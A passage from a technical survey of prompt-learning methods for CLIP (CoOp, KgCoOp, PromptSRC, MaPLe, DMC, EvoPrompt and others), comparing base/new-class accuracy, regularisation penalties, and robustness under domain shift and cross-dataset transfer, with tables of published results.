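| Unlinked prompts | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
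| Prompts as multiples of one vector | 83.70 | 71.39 | 77.06 |
| With a penalty for moving away from CLIP's original outputs | 83.60 | 74.48 | 78.78 |
| With drift correction | 83.78 | 75.12 | 79.20 |
| With shared multipliers (MMLoP) | 83.79 | 75.98 | 79.70 |

Cutting the parameters alone lowered H by 0.45 points. Adding the penalty then raised it by 1.72, the largest gain in the table. The link added 0.86 points on new classes, which is better evidence for linking the encoders than MaPLe's own ablation. The result also shows that a useful link doesn't require millions of parameters. Sharing the multipliers even removes four values per layer.

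Drift correction averages, over the classes, how training has shifted the class vectors from CLIP's originals, and subtracts this average from every class vector. The subtraction has an effect because MMLoP then rescales each class vector to length 1, and because the penalty applies to the corrected vectors. Otherwise it would change the dot product of x with every class vector by the same amount, and no prediction would change.

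MMLoP's H is 1.15 points above MaPLe's original result, but on new classes MMLoP is ahead on only four of the 11 datasets, with gains of 5.87 points on EuroSAT and 4.27 on flowers. It is slightly behind on the other seven.

MMLoP's smaller parameter count has little practical benefit. Training takes 20.28 milliseconds per image, compared with 19.75 for MaPLe, and slightly more memory, because both methods still run CLIP's full encoders at every step. MMLoP also makes 30 passes over the data instead of five. The storage saving is modest once a MaPLe user deletes the maps, which leaves 23,040 numbers to store, about twice MMLoP's 11,556.

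## Training losses that keep the prompt close to the original CLIP

MMLoP's largest gain came from a penalty for moving away from CLIP's original outputs. Several prompt-learning methods rest on this idea, and most of them add the penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + λD

D measures how far training has moved the model from zero-shot CLIP, and the weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that distance. With λ = 0, the loss depends only on the labelled images of the base classes, as in CoOp. With a very large λ, the model ends up close to zero-shot CLIP, so the penalty alone can't raise accuracy on new classes much above the zero-shot level. Any further gain has to come from what the model learns about the task as a whole from the base-class images.

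### KgCoOp

KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization) adds a penalty to CoOp's training loss that keeps the learned class vectors close to CLIP's. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) found that CoOp lost more accuracy on new classes in datasets where its class vectors had moved further from CLIP's. The texture dataset had both the largest shift and the largest relative loss, 20.63%.

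For a training image x with label y, KgCoOp's loss is

L = −log [exp(cos(x, w_y) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(x, wᵢ) / τ)] + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²

Here wᵢ is the class vector from the learned prompt, wᵢ⁰ is the one from the hand-written prompt, and N is the number of base classes. The first term is CoOp's loss. The second is the average squared distance between the learned and original class vectors, weighted by λ = 8.

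If the class vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰). If every class vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original, the penalty is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, about three times the cross-entropy loss of 0.05 for the dog in the earlier example. Even a small shift therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions considerably.

The sum covers only base classes, but it also protects new ones, because a shared context that keeps "dog" and "cat" near their original positions will probably not move "wolf" far either.

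In Yao and colleagues' own runs, the penalty raised accuracy on new classes by 5.6 points, lowered accuracy on base classes by 1.9 points and did not slow training. With the ResNet-50 encoder and eight shots, new-class accuracy rose by 9.8 points, from 58.05% to 67.86%, while base-class accuracy fell by 0.6 points. More labelled images did not improve CoOp's accuracy on new classes, which stayed at about 68% with 4, 8 or 16 shots.

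The penalty reduces accuracy more as the number of training images grows. Ghiasvand and colleagues compared published results for prompts trained on all the classes of each dataset. KgCoOp trailed a 16-vector CoOp prompt by 0.1 points with four shots, 0.8 with eight and 2.7 with 16. CLIP's original vectors are a useful guide when there are few images, but with more images, staying close to them seems to limit what the prompt can learn. The longer CoOp prompt may also explain part of the gap.

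### Filtered gradients, constrained outputs and altered inputs

ProGrad serves the same purpose but changes the gradient instead of adding a penalty. As Yao and colleagues describe it, ProGrad compares each update with a direction that represents the knowledge in the original prompt, and discards updates that conflict with it. They object that this discards much of what the model could learn from the labelled images. ProGrad is also slower, taking 22 milliseconds per training image against 6 for KgCoOp.

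PromptSRC trains separate prompts in the text and image encoders, without MaPLe's link between them. It penalizes differences from the original CLIP in the image vectors, the class vectors and the predictions. Constraining the predictions matters because a small difference in the vectors can change how the model ranks the classes or leave the ranking the same.

Ghiasvand and colleagues modelled MMLoP's penalty on PromptSRC's and write it as

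λ₁‖w − w⁰‖₁ + λ₂‖x − x⁰‖₁ + D_KL

The first two terms sum the absolute changes in the class vector and the image vector. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of class probabilities differs from another. MMLoP averages the divergence over both directions of comparison, while PromptSRC uses only one.

*Consistency-Guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Roy and Etemad, 2023) introduces CoPrompt, which builds on MaPLe's linked prompts. CoPrompt penalises the angle between the trained model's vectors and the original model's vectors in both encoders. The original model receives different inputs from the trained one. Its text encoder receives a more descriptive sentence about the class, written by a language model, and its image encoder receives a randomly altered copy of the picture. The trained model therefore has to match the information CLIP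 holds about a class, not just its output for one sentence. CoPrompt also adds adapters, small trainable networks that transform the encoders' output vectors.

The table gives the published averages over the 11 datasets, in per cent, with the ViT-B/16 encoder and 16 shots.

| Method | How it stays close to CLIP | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | no training | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
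| CoOp | no constraint | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| ProGrad | discards conflicting updates | 82.48 | 70.75 | 76.16 |
| KgCoOp | penalises shifts in the class vectors | 80.73 | 73.60 | 77.00 |
| PromptSRC | penalises changes in both encoders' vectors and in predictions | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| CoPrompt | penalises changes in both encoders' vectors, with altered inputs | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |

KgCoOp's average accuracy on new classes is slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's, although it is ahead on seven of the 11 datasets. Its results on textures, flowers and aircraft pull the average down. PromptSRC and CoPrompt both have higher averages than zero-shot CLIP. Nearly all of MaPLe's lead over zero-shot CLIP came from EuroSAT, but without that dataset PromptSRC still leads by 1.1 points and CoPrompt by 1.9.

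A penalty doesn't always lower accuracy on base classes. PromptSRC matches the base accuracy of the unconstrained, unlinked prompts in MMLoP's ablation, and its accuracy on new classes is 4.3 points higher. The two may differ in other settings, but the comparison suggests that prompts in both encoders can fit the base classes while staying close to CLIP.

PromptSRC's exact score is uncertain. Ghiasvand and colleagues give it an H of 79.62 instead of 79.97, mostly because they report a result 5.6 points lower on EuroSAT's new classes. MMLoP's 79.70 beats the lower figure but not the higher one.

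### The case against a single prompt

All of these methods require one set of prompts to both fit the base classes and stay close to CLIP. Marouf and colleagues argue that this shared set, not the choice of penalty, limits accuracy.

Their starting point is *MERGETUNE* (2026), which draws on research into mode connectivity. When two models have learned the same task separately, a path of intermediate models with low loss often connects them. MERGETUNE continues training a finished model in search of one with such connections to both zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned model. For a CoOp or KgCoOp prompt, Marouf and colleagues write the loss as

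L = L_CE(w) + λR(w) + β · average over α of L_CE(w_α)

R is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the current class vectors w and CLIP's originals. The vectors w_α are mixtures of the class vectors from the start of this stage and the current ones, with α running from 0 to 1. The last term makes all these mixtures classify the base images well.

Marouf and colleagues ran MERGETUNE on flowers, Caltech101, food and pets, starting once from CoOp and once from KgCoOp, and then measured the angle between the gradients of L_CE and R. The cosine was negative in all eight cases, from −0.21 to −0.96, so a step that reduced one loss most quickly would have increased the other.

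Some opposition is unavoidable at the end of training, however. Where training on L_CE + λR has settled, the total gradient is zero, so

∇L_CE = −λ∇R

and the cosine is exactly −1, unless both gradients are zero. This holds even if the compromise costs very little accuracy. Marouf and colleagues attribute the values above −1 to incomplete convergence and to the path term. The strength of the opposition also did not predict how much a second prompt helped (a correlation of −0.05).

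#### What the stationarity lemma proves

The same equation gives the paper's stationarity lemma, which states that, to first order, no small step from a stationary point reduces both the cross-entropy loss and the penalty. If a small step d lowers the cross-entropy loss to first order, then ∇L_CE · d is negative, so ∇R · d = −(1/λ) ∇L_CE · d is positive and the step increases the penalty.

A model with one parameter θ shows what this means. Let the loss for fitting the base classes be θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and let the loss for leaving CLIP be (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Training minimises

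(1 − λ)θ² + λ(θ − 1)²

and ends at θ = λ. With λ = 0.8, that is θ = 0.8, where the first loss is 0.64 and the second 0.04. Changing λ moves θ along the line between 0 and 1, but no value brings both losses to zero.

If each loss has its own parameter, one parameter can settle at 0 and the other at 1, so both losses become zero. But the user still needs a single classifier. Mixing the two parameters with a weight of 0.2 on the first gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same compromise as before. In this model, a second parameter only lets the user choose the compromise after training instead of before.

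Real prompts have thousands of dimensions, so a path between two prompts can pass through points that no single-prompt compromise reaches. The lemma does not show whether those points are better or worse. It also does not show that a single-prompt solution is poor, because the best possible compromise satisfies the same condition. The lemma applies to training losses, not accuracies. Minimising the penalty completely would only recover zero-shot CLIP, which is less accurate than PromptSRC on new classes.

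#### Seven attempts to improve the single prompt

The case for a second prompt therefore depends on experiments. Marouf and colleagues tried seven modifications of the single-prompt method on Caltech101 and flowers, including a penalty that weights classes unequally, a λ that shrinks during training, and a term that trains the prompt to match CLIP's predictions. The largest gains in H were 0.40 points on Caltech101 and 0.36 on flowers. Retuning λ alone gained 0.22 points on Caltech101 and 0.26 on flowers.

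Most modifications that helped on one dataset did not help on the other. Imitating CLIP's predictions gave the 0.40-point gain on Caltech101 but lost 2.37 points on flowers, where CLIP's predictions are much less accurate. Each result comes from one training run, so chance could account for the small gains. These seven modifications look unpromising, but the experiment doesn't rule out a better loss for a single prompt.

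### Two prompts and a trained path

Marouf and colleagues' alternative, Decoupled Mode Connectivity (DMC), trains two prompts. Both start as copies of the same finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt:

- The specialisation prompt learns from cross-entropy on the base classes. A weak extra term, the Visual Anchor, keeps its predictions for each image near those of zero-shot CLIP.
- The generalisation prompt learns from the penalty R, with a weight of 8, which pulls its class vectors back towards CLIP's.

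Training also has to make mixtures of the two useful. At each step, DMC draws a random α between 0 and 1 and computes

w_α = w_gen + α(w_spec − w_gen)

for every class. It rescales the result to length 1 and adds the cross-entropy loss of this mixed classifier, with a weight of 4. The mixing takes place between class vectors and not between context vectors, because the text encoder is nonlinear and a straight line between two prompts would not give a straight line between classifiers.

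After training, DMC fixes α at 0.20 and stores one mixed vector per class, so classification is as fast as with CoOp. The mixed vector is much closer to the generalisation vector than to the specialisation vector. With CoOp as the starting point, the two final class vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.63. For a pair with that similarity, the mixed vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the generalisation vector and 0.75 with the specialisation vector.

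The two aims are not fully separated, because the path term sends cross-entropy gradients to both prompts. This seems to help, since replacing the generalisation prompt with CLIP's original class vectors lowered H by 2.5 points on flowers and 7.4 on EuroSAT, even though that prompt ends up very close to zero-shot CLIP.

#### Gains over MERGETUNE

When both methods started from CoOp, DMC's average H was 77.23 against MERGETUNE's 76.45, and DMC was ahead on nine of the 11 datasets. When both started from KgCoOp, the averages were 76.76 and 76.43, and DMC was ahead on eight. On cars, its lead from the CoOp start was 1.83 points, far more than the variation between runs. Its largest lead, 2.30 points on EuroSAT, was smaller than that dataset's standard deviation of almost 4 points.

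The comparison may favour DMC, because Marouf and colleagues evaluated it at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on base classes but evaluated MERGETUNE at the end of training.

Most of the improvement over CoOp comes from the penalty rather than the second prompt. The table shows the results on the flowers, Caltech101, cars and EuroSAT datasets as the researchers changed parts of the method. H is averaged over the four datasets and three runs.

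| Version | H |
|---|---|
| CoOp | 79.52 |
| One prompt with the path term (MERGETUNE without penalty) | 79.26 |
| One prompt with the path term and penalty (MERGETUNE) | 81.48 |
| Two prompts with the path term, no penalty | 78.07 |
| Two prompts with the path term and penalty | 81.84 |
| With the Visual Anchor added (DMC) | 81.95 |

The penalty raises the single prompt's score by 2.22 points, and adding the second prompt raises it by another 0.36. Without the penalty, both prompts converge to the same specialised solution.

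Retuning the single prompt can close even this gap on some datasets. In another three runs on flowers, a MERGETUNE prompt with λ = 10 reached 84.24. Two prompts without the Visual Anchor reached 84.15 at the same path weight as DMC, although the researchers picked the best α for each run after seeing the results. On Caltech101, two prompts still led by 0.36 points.

#### Where it fails

When DMC starts from KgCoOp, its H is only 0.05 points above KgCoOp's published result, with both averaged the same way, and MERGETUNE scores below that published result. Training with KgCoOp's penalty from the beginning already gives nearly all the benefit, so the extra stage is most useful for someone who already has a CoOp prompt.

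DMC also fails with MMA, a method that trains adapters in both encoders. The two sets of class vectors end up almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so every mixture gives nearly the same classifier. DMC's H of 73.16 is 0.58 points better than MERGETUNE's, but more than 6 points below MMA alone. Enlarging the generalisation adapter moved the two solutions apart and gained 2.8 points on flowers, but the result was still well below MMA's. Enlarging it further caused overfitting.

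Marouf and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds for penalties that treat all classes alike, because unequal weights make the prompt store information about particular base classes that is useless for new ones. Their proof assumes that a prompt trained with an equal penalty contains no information about the base classes, but cross-entropy training would normally violate that assumption. However, the one unequal penalty they trained with did better than the equal one by about 0.2 points on each of two datasets.

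### The benchmark in 2026

Some methods that still train one set of prompts against a combined loss have scored higher. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPrompt, which reaches 85.90% on base classes and 78.35% on new ones, an H of 81.95. It beats zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of all 11 datasets. *ProCAP* comes next, with an H of 81.33 calculated from its average accuracies.

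EvoPrompt generates the prompts for layers 6 to 12 of both encoders from one shared set of five vectors. Each layer has its own projection, a matrix that turns the shared vectors into that layer's prompts. After each pass over the data, EvoPrompt freezes the direction of that pass's change to the projection. Later passes can still strengthen or weaken the change and add new ones. This is meant to keep the general features that prompts learn early in training from being lost to more specialised ones. EvoPrompt also penalises the angle between the vectors that the trained model and the original CLIP produce, for both encoders.

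In an ablation on ImageNet, this penalty raised H by 1.31 points, more than any other component. Accuracy rose from 76.45% to 77.98% on base classes and from 70.98% to 72.10% on new ones. Even with one set of prompts, a penalty that keeps them close to CLIP can therefore improve accuracy on both base and new classes by reducing overfitting, although the two training losses may conflict.

Zhang and colleagues left out methods that use language models or large sets of unlabelled images, so 81.95 may not be the highest score on the benchmark.

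#### Adapters and low-rank tuning

Other methods also adapt CLIP by training a small number of parameters. CLIP-LoRA adds a low-rank correction, the product of two thin matrices, to attention weights in both encoders. 2SFS tunes CLIP in two stages. The table compares published averages for the ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Method | Type | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-LoRA | low-rank tuning | 85.32 | 70.63 | 77.28 |
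| MMA | adapters | 83.20 | 76.80 | 79.87 |
| PromptSRC | prompts | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| 2SFS | two-stage tuning | 85.55 | 75.48 | 80.20 |
| CoPrompt | prompts and adapters | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |
| ProCAP | prompts and attention modules | 85.43 | 77.61 | 81.33 |
| EvoPrompt | prompts | 85.90 | 78.35 | 81.95 |

MMA, PromptSRC and 2SFS score within 0.33 points of one another, a smaller gap than the one between reported scores for PromptSRC. The type of tuning therefore matters less here than the details of each method. Like CoOp, CLIP-LoRA has high accuracy on base classes but loses accuracy on new ones.

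The order changes when every class has training images. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' 16-shot comparison, CLIP-LoRA leads with 83.0%, followed by MMLoP with 81.5% and MMA with 81.0%. CoOp reaches 80.0% and KgCoOp 77.3%. With four shots, MMLoP and CLIP-LoRA are nearly level, at 77.5% and 77.4%. H matters little to someone who will never add classes, and with 16 images per class CLIP-LoRA looks like the better choice.

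### Newer encoders

Nearly all these rankings come from tests on the original CLIP. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* tests three of the prompt methods on PE-Core, a newer image-text model from Meta. The table compares those results with the published ones for CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | New, CLIP | H, CLIP | New, PE-Core | H, PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.2 | 71.7 | 85.8 | not given |
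| CoOp | 63.2 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| KgCoOp | 73.6 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| PromptSRC | 76.1 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 |

The three trained methods rank in the same order by H, but PromptSRC's lead over KgCoOp shrinks from 3 points to 0.5. On new classes, KgCoOp is now slightly ahead of PromptSRC, and both beat the zero-shot prompt. CoOp still loses 4.5 points of accuracy on new classes. This is much less than the original 11-point loss on CLIP, but close to the loss that two groups measured on CLIP after short training, so the newer encoder may not be why the loss is smaller.

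The same paper proposes TASP, which trains a simple classifier on frozen encoders and keeps the zero-shot accuracy on new classes. On PE-Core, its H is 87.8, between those of KgCoOp and PromptSRC. The best prompt method scores 0.4 points higher than this simpler approach.

On SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, CoOp reaches 82.5% on base classes and 79.7% on new ones. TASP, which also uses a second image encoder, DINOv3, reaches 90.0% and 80.7%. The comparison includes only CoOp, so it doesn't show whether KgCoOp or PromptSRC would match TASP.

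The choice of encoder affects accuracy more than the choice of prompt. Without any further training, PE-Core is 7.5 points more accurate on new classes than CLIP with EvoPrompt.

### Choosing the penalty without new classes

A user who wants to protect accuracy on classes that don't exist yet has no images of them for setting λ or α, and validation images of the base classes are no substitute. In one DMC run on flowers without the penalty, accuracy was 97.72% on base classes and 65.32% on new ones. With a penalty weight of 10, it was 94.97% on base classes and 76.03% on new ones. Choosing the weight by base accuracy would have meant using no penalty and losing almost 11 points on new classes.

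Marouf and colleagues found the same problem with DMC's mixing coefficient. Base accuracy rises steadily with α, so validation on base classes selects a value near 1. On flowers, the resulting H was 3.5 points lower than with the best value in hindsight. They also tried splitting the base classes in half and treating one half as new, but this was no better because the prompts had already been trained on both halves.

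The fixed value of 0.20 came from results on flowers and Caltech101, including accuracy on the new classes. It also worked well on eight other datasets, averaging 0.18 points below the best value for each. The choice of those two datasets made little difference, since 47 of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 datasets would have led to a value between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst pair, Food101 and ImageNet, would have led to 0.45 and lost 1.19 points on the others. It is therefore reasonable to use a setting that worked on several other datasets without tuning it further.

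Small differences between published methods deserve caution for the same reason. When Zhang and colleagues varied EvoPrompt's penalty weight between 0.2 and 2, its H on ImageNet ranged from 73.80 to 74.92. EvoPrompt leads MMA by 0.90 points at their chosen weight of 0.5, but by less than 0.2 points at a weight of 0.2 or 1.

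## What happens when the images or the dataset change

Researchers usually test domain shift and cross-dataset transfer with the same prompt, trained on 16 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They apply it without further training, either to other pictures of the same classes or to datasets with other classes.

### Four variants of ImageNet

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings and other renditions. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

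The table shows published accuracies in per cent for the ViT-B/16 encoder. The last two columns give the average over the four variants and how far that average is below the ImageNet accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.73 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 | 57.18 | 9.55 |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 | 59.28 | 12.23 |
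| CoCoOp | 71.02 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 | 59.91 | 11.11 |
| MaPLe | 70.72 | 64.07 | 49.15 | 50.90 | 76.98 | 60.28 | 10.44 |

All three learned prompts beat the single hand-written prompt on every variant. But CoOp gains 4.8 points on ImageNet and only 2.1 on the variants, so less than half of its improvement carries over. MaPLe gains 4.0 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on the variants.

The three methods rank in opposite orders on ImageNet and on its variants, and training length may be part of the reason. For this test, MaPLe had prompts in only three layers and trained for two passes over the data, while CoCoOp's recipe uses 10 passes and CoOp's original ImageNet recipe uses 50. Shorter training recovered most of the accuracy CoOp had lost on new classes, and it might help on the variants too.

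CoOp's gain on the variants also depends on the number of context vectors. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with the hand-written prompt on the four variants using four encoders. With 16 context vectors, CoOp did worse in five of the 16 comparisons, all on sketches or renditions. With four vectors, it did worse in only one.

A linear probe did much worse in the same experiments. With ViT-B/16, its accuracy was 0.9 points below zero-shot CLIP's on ImageNet but 10.9 points below on the variants. This is probably because the probe, unlike CoOp, does not use the class names.

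### Accuracy and robustness

Zhou and colleagues concluded that CoOp makes CLIP more robust to changes in the images or the dataset. The two common ways to measure this robustness give different results.

Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on the shifted images when one modifies a model. By this measure CoOp helps, since it gains 2.1 points. However, models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more accurate on its variants too, so some gain is to be expected from any improvement. Effective robustness subtracts the expected part. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it for a model f as

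ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the variant. The function β, fitted to ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, predicts acc₂ from acc₁.

On ImageNetV2, for example, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points, according to Fang and colleagues. If β subtracts 12 points from ImageNet accuracy, it predicts 54.7% for zero-shot CLIP. CLIP actually scores 60.8%, so its effective robustness is 6.1 points. CoOp's predicted accuracy is 59.5% and its actual accuracy is 64.2%, so its effective robustness is 4.7 points. MaPLe's is about 5.4 points.

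The real β is probably higher, which would make the loss larger. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), the ViT-B/16 ImageNet classifier is 8.1 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 11.4 points more accurate on ImageNetV2, or 1.4 points for each point on ImageNet. The ratio is even higher on the other three ImageNet variants.

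CoOp would raise average effective robustness over the four variants only if that ratio were below 0.44, and MaPLe only if it were below 0.78. The observed ratios are far from these thresholds, though the comparison is rough because the two classifiers are more accurate on ImageNet than any of the prompted models. Learned prompts therefore seem to make CLIP more accurate on changed images while slightly reducing its effective robustness. Most of that robustness remains, since CoOp loses 7.3 points on ImageNetV2 and an ordinary classifier loses 12.

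#### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's unusual robustness comes from its prompts. They ran more than a hundred combinations of hand-written templates, random words and alternative class names, using 1 to 80 templates at a time. The wording strongly affected accuracy. Some combinations also raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect.

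A smaller drop is therefore not always an improvement. If random guesses replaced half of zero-shot CLIP's answers, its accuracy would be about 33% on ImageNet and 29% on the variants, and the drop would shrink from 9.6 points to less than 5. MaPLe does improve on CoOp, because it has both a smaller drop and higher accuracy on the variants.

The training images turned out to be the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from Flickr. They trained one model to match these images with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from a much more varied collection. In another experiment, on 15 million Flickr images, a model that used captions only to look up class names was nearly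 as robust as one trained like CLIP.

CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it keeps what the encoder learned from varied pictures during pretraining. That fits the results on the ImageNet variants, where CoOp has little effect on robustness. MaPLe can change the image vectors, but it learns from the same ImageNet photographs as CoOp.

### A stronger hand-written baseline

Learned prompts look better when compared with a single hand-written prompt than with an ensemble. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's method of averaging 80 hand-written prompts. With ViT-B/16, it scored 62.52% on ImageNetV2, 48.47% on ImageNet-Sketch, 49.39% on ImageNet-A and 77.82% on ImageNet-R. Its average of 59.55% is slightly above CoOp's and 0.7 points below MaPLe's, without any training on ImageNet.

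Wang and colleagues' ensemble scored 66.94% on ImageNet itself, while Zhou and colleagues' scored 68.74%, so the evaluations may differ in detail. Differences of a few tenths of a point between CoOp and the ensemble therefore mean little. Even so, averaging hand-written prompts can provide most of the benefit of a learned prompt on drawings and paintings.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training could improve on the ensemble. Their method learns prompts made of real tokens, replacing one token at a time with whichever candidate lowers the classification loss the most. The resulting prompts raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.57 points but lowered average accuracy on the four variants by 0.07 points. They also slightly lowered accuracy on a test with photographs of objects in unusual positions and on two tests with video frames. Context vectors might behave differently from real words,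 but these results are evidence that what a prompt learns from ImageNet beyond a good ensemble is mostly specific to ImageNet.

The variants may also overstate how well CLIP handles unfamiliar images, because some of the test images could resemble its pretraining data. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely matched images in a large public collection that overlaps with that data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose artificially altered images are unlikely to appear on the internet.

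### Noise, blur and weather

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include random noise, several types of blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Most of the resulting images are of kinds that would have been rare in CLIP's training data, unlike the drawings in ImageNet-R.

CLIP did worse on them than ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same type of encoder, and the learned word prompts scored about the same as the hand-written ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder, since these prompts change only the class vectors compared with the image. That reasoning should also apply to CoOp, but it applies less clearly to MaPLe, whose prompts enter the image encoder. The experiment did not include either method.

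In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested corruptions that take account of a scene's depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. CLIP models with convolutional image encoders held up better than those with transformers, especially when the corruption was severe. Most prompt-learning experiments use a transformer image encoder.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

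Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a prompt trained on one set of pictures might learn spurious correlations. If every training picture of a cow shows grass, for example, the prompt could bias the model towards "cow" for any green picture. The four ImageNet variants don't isolate this problem, because they change the style, source or difficulty of the pictures as well as the surroundings.

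DOSCO-2k is a closer test. It uses a network trained to recognise places to divide the pictures in seven datasets into domains by context. Researchers train a prompt on 1,600 images per dataset, use another 400 for validation, and test it on contexts absent from both. The table gives the average accuracies, in per cent, that Zhou and colleagues measured.

| Encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
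|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

On DOSCO-2k, CoOp matched or beat CoCoOp with three of the four encoders, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' conclusion from the ImageNet variants that prompts conditioned on the image cope better with domain shift. With ViT-B/16, CoCoOp was ahead on four of the seven datasets, but CoOp led by 3.7 points on cars, 2.0 on aircraft and 1.9 on human actions. Cars and aircraft are also where CoCoOp fell furthest behind CoOp on base classes. The difference on DOSCO-2k may therefore come from how well each method learns the classes it is trained on, and have little to do with context.

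Both methods clearly beat zero-shot CLIP, so much of what they learned was useful in new contexts. Because the published results don't include accuracy in the familiar contexts, we can't tell how much accuracy fell when the context changed, or whether the prompts relied on backgrounds at all.

Tu and colleagues looked at individual visual factors instead, using ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images for factors such as unusual pose, background, colour and size. For each factor, they compared a model's accuracy on the affected images with its overall accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP did better than ordinary classifiers on six of ten factors, worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. CoOp and PromptSRC preserved this pattern, but ordinary fine-tuning improved results on partly visible objects and worsened them on unusual textures.

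The same study found that CoOp's confidence stayed well matched to its accuracy on ImageNet and several of its variants. CoOp's overconfidence on new classes therefore doesn't seem to extend to classes it was trained on when the images differ from the training images.

### Transfer to other datasets

The published transfer results for CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe leave out zero-shot CLIP, so it is hard to tell whether the transferred prompts help. The table adds the zero-shot accuracies that Mrabah and colleagues measured on the same ten datasets with the same encoder.

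| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.3 | 93.70 | 94.43 | 93.53 |
| OxfordPets | 88.3 | 89.14 | 90.14 | 90.49 |
| StanfordCars | 65.5 | 64.51 | 65.32 | 65.57 |
| Flowers102 | 67.4 | 68.71 | 71.88 | 72.23 |
| Food101 | 85.2 | 85.30 | 86.06 | 86.20 |
| FGVCAircraft | 23.9 | 18.47 | 22.94 | 24.74 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 | 64.15 | 67.36 | 67.01 |
| DTD | 44.4 | 41.92 | 45.73 | 46.49 |
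| EuroSAT | 42.2 | 46.39 | 45.37 | 48.06 |
| UCF101 | 65.2 | 66.55 | 68.21 | 68.69 |
| Average | 63.8 | 63.88 | 65.74 | 66.30 |

The CoOp prompt transferred from ImageNet is no better on average than zero-shot CLIP. It is 5.4 points worse on aircraft and 2.5 points worse on textures, but slightly better on most of the other datasets. CoCoOp is 1.9 points better than zero-shot CLIP, and MaPLe is 2.5 points better.

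A second estimate of the zero-shot CLIP baseline is higher, at about 65.1% for the ten datasets other than ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 65.22% over all 11 datasets in their joint test of base and new classes, and removing ImageNet's 66.73% gives (11 × 65.22 − 66.73) / 10. Compared with this baseline, CoOp is 1.2 points worse, CoCoOp is 0.7 points better and MaPLe is 1.2 points better.

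Most of the hand-written prompts include a hint about the subject, which the transferred prompt lacks. But a user who knows that the pictures show aircraft can write that in the prompt. An ensemble of hand-written prompts might do better still, and the comparisons don't include one. So there is little reason to reuse a CoOp prompt from ImageNet on a different dataset. The case for MaPLe is stronger, but an advantage of one or two points is small for a method that must first train on 16,000 images.

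MaPLe's lead over CoCoOp is also narrow. It averages 0.56 points, and EuroSAT alone accounts for almost half of it.

### Satellites, hospitals and camera traps

Someone who works with satellite images is unlikely to train prompts on ImageNet. Dimitrovski and colleagues tested transfer between aerial and satellite datasets. For each of nine such datasets, they took prompts trained on 16 images per class and applied them to the other eight.

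Accuracy generally fell when prompts learned on one dataset were tested on another. PromptSRC, which penalises departures from the original CLIP, was the most accurate of four methods for most pairs of datasets. MaPLe did best on several of the more dissimilar pairs. CoOp and CoCoOp did best only in isolated cases, where the two datasets had similar images or classes. The comparison did not include zero-shot CLIP, so some of the transferred prompts may have been less accurate than a hand-written prompt such as "a satellite photo of [CLASS]".

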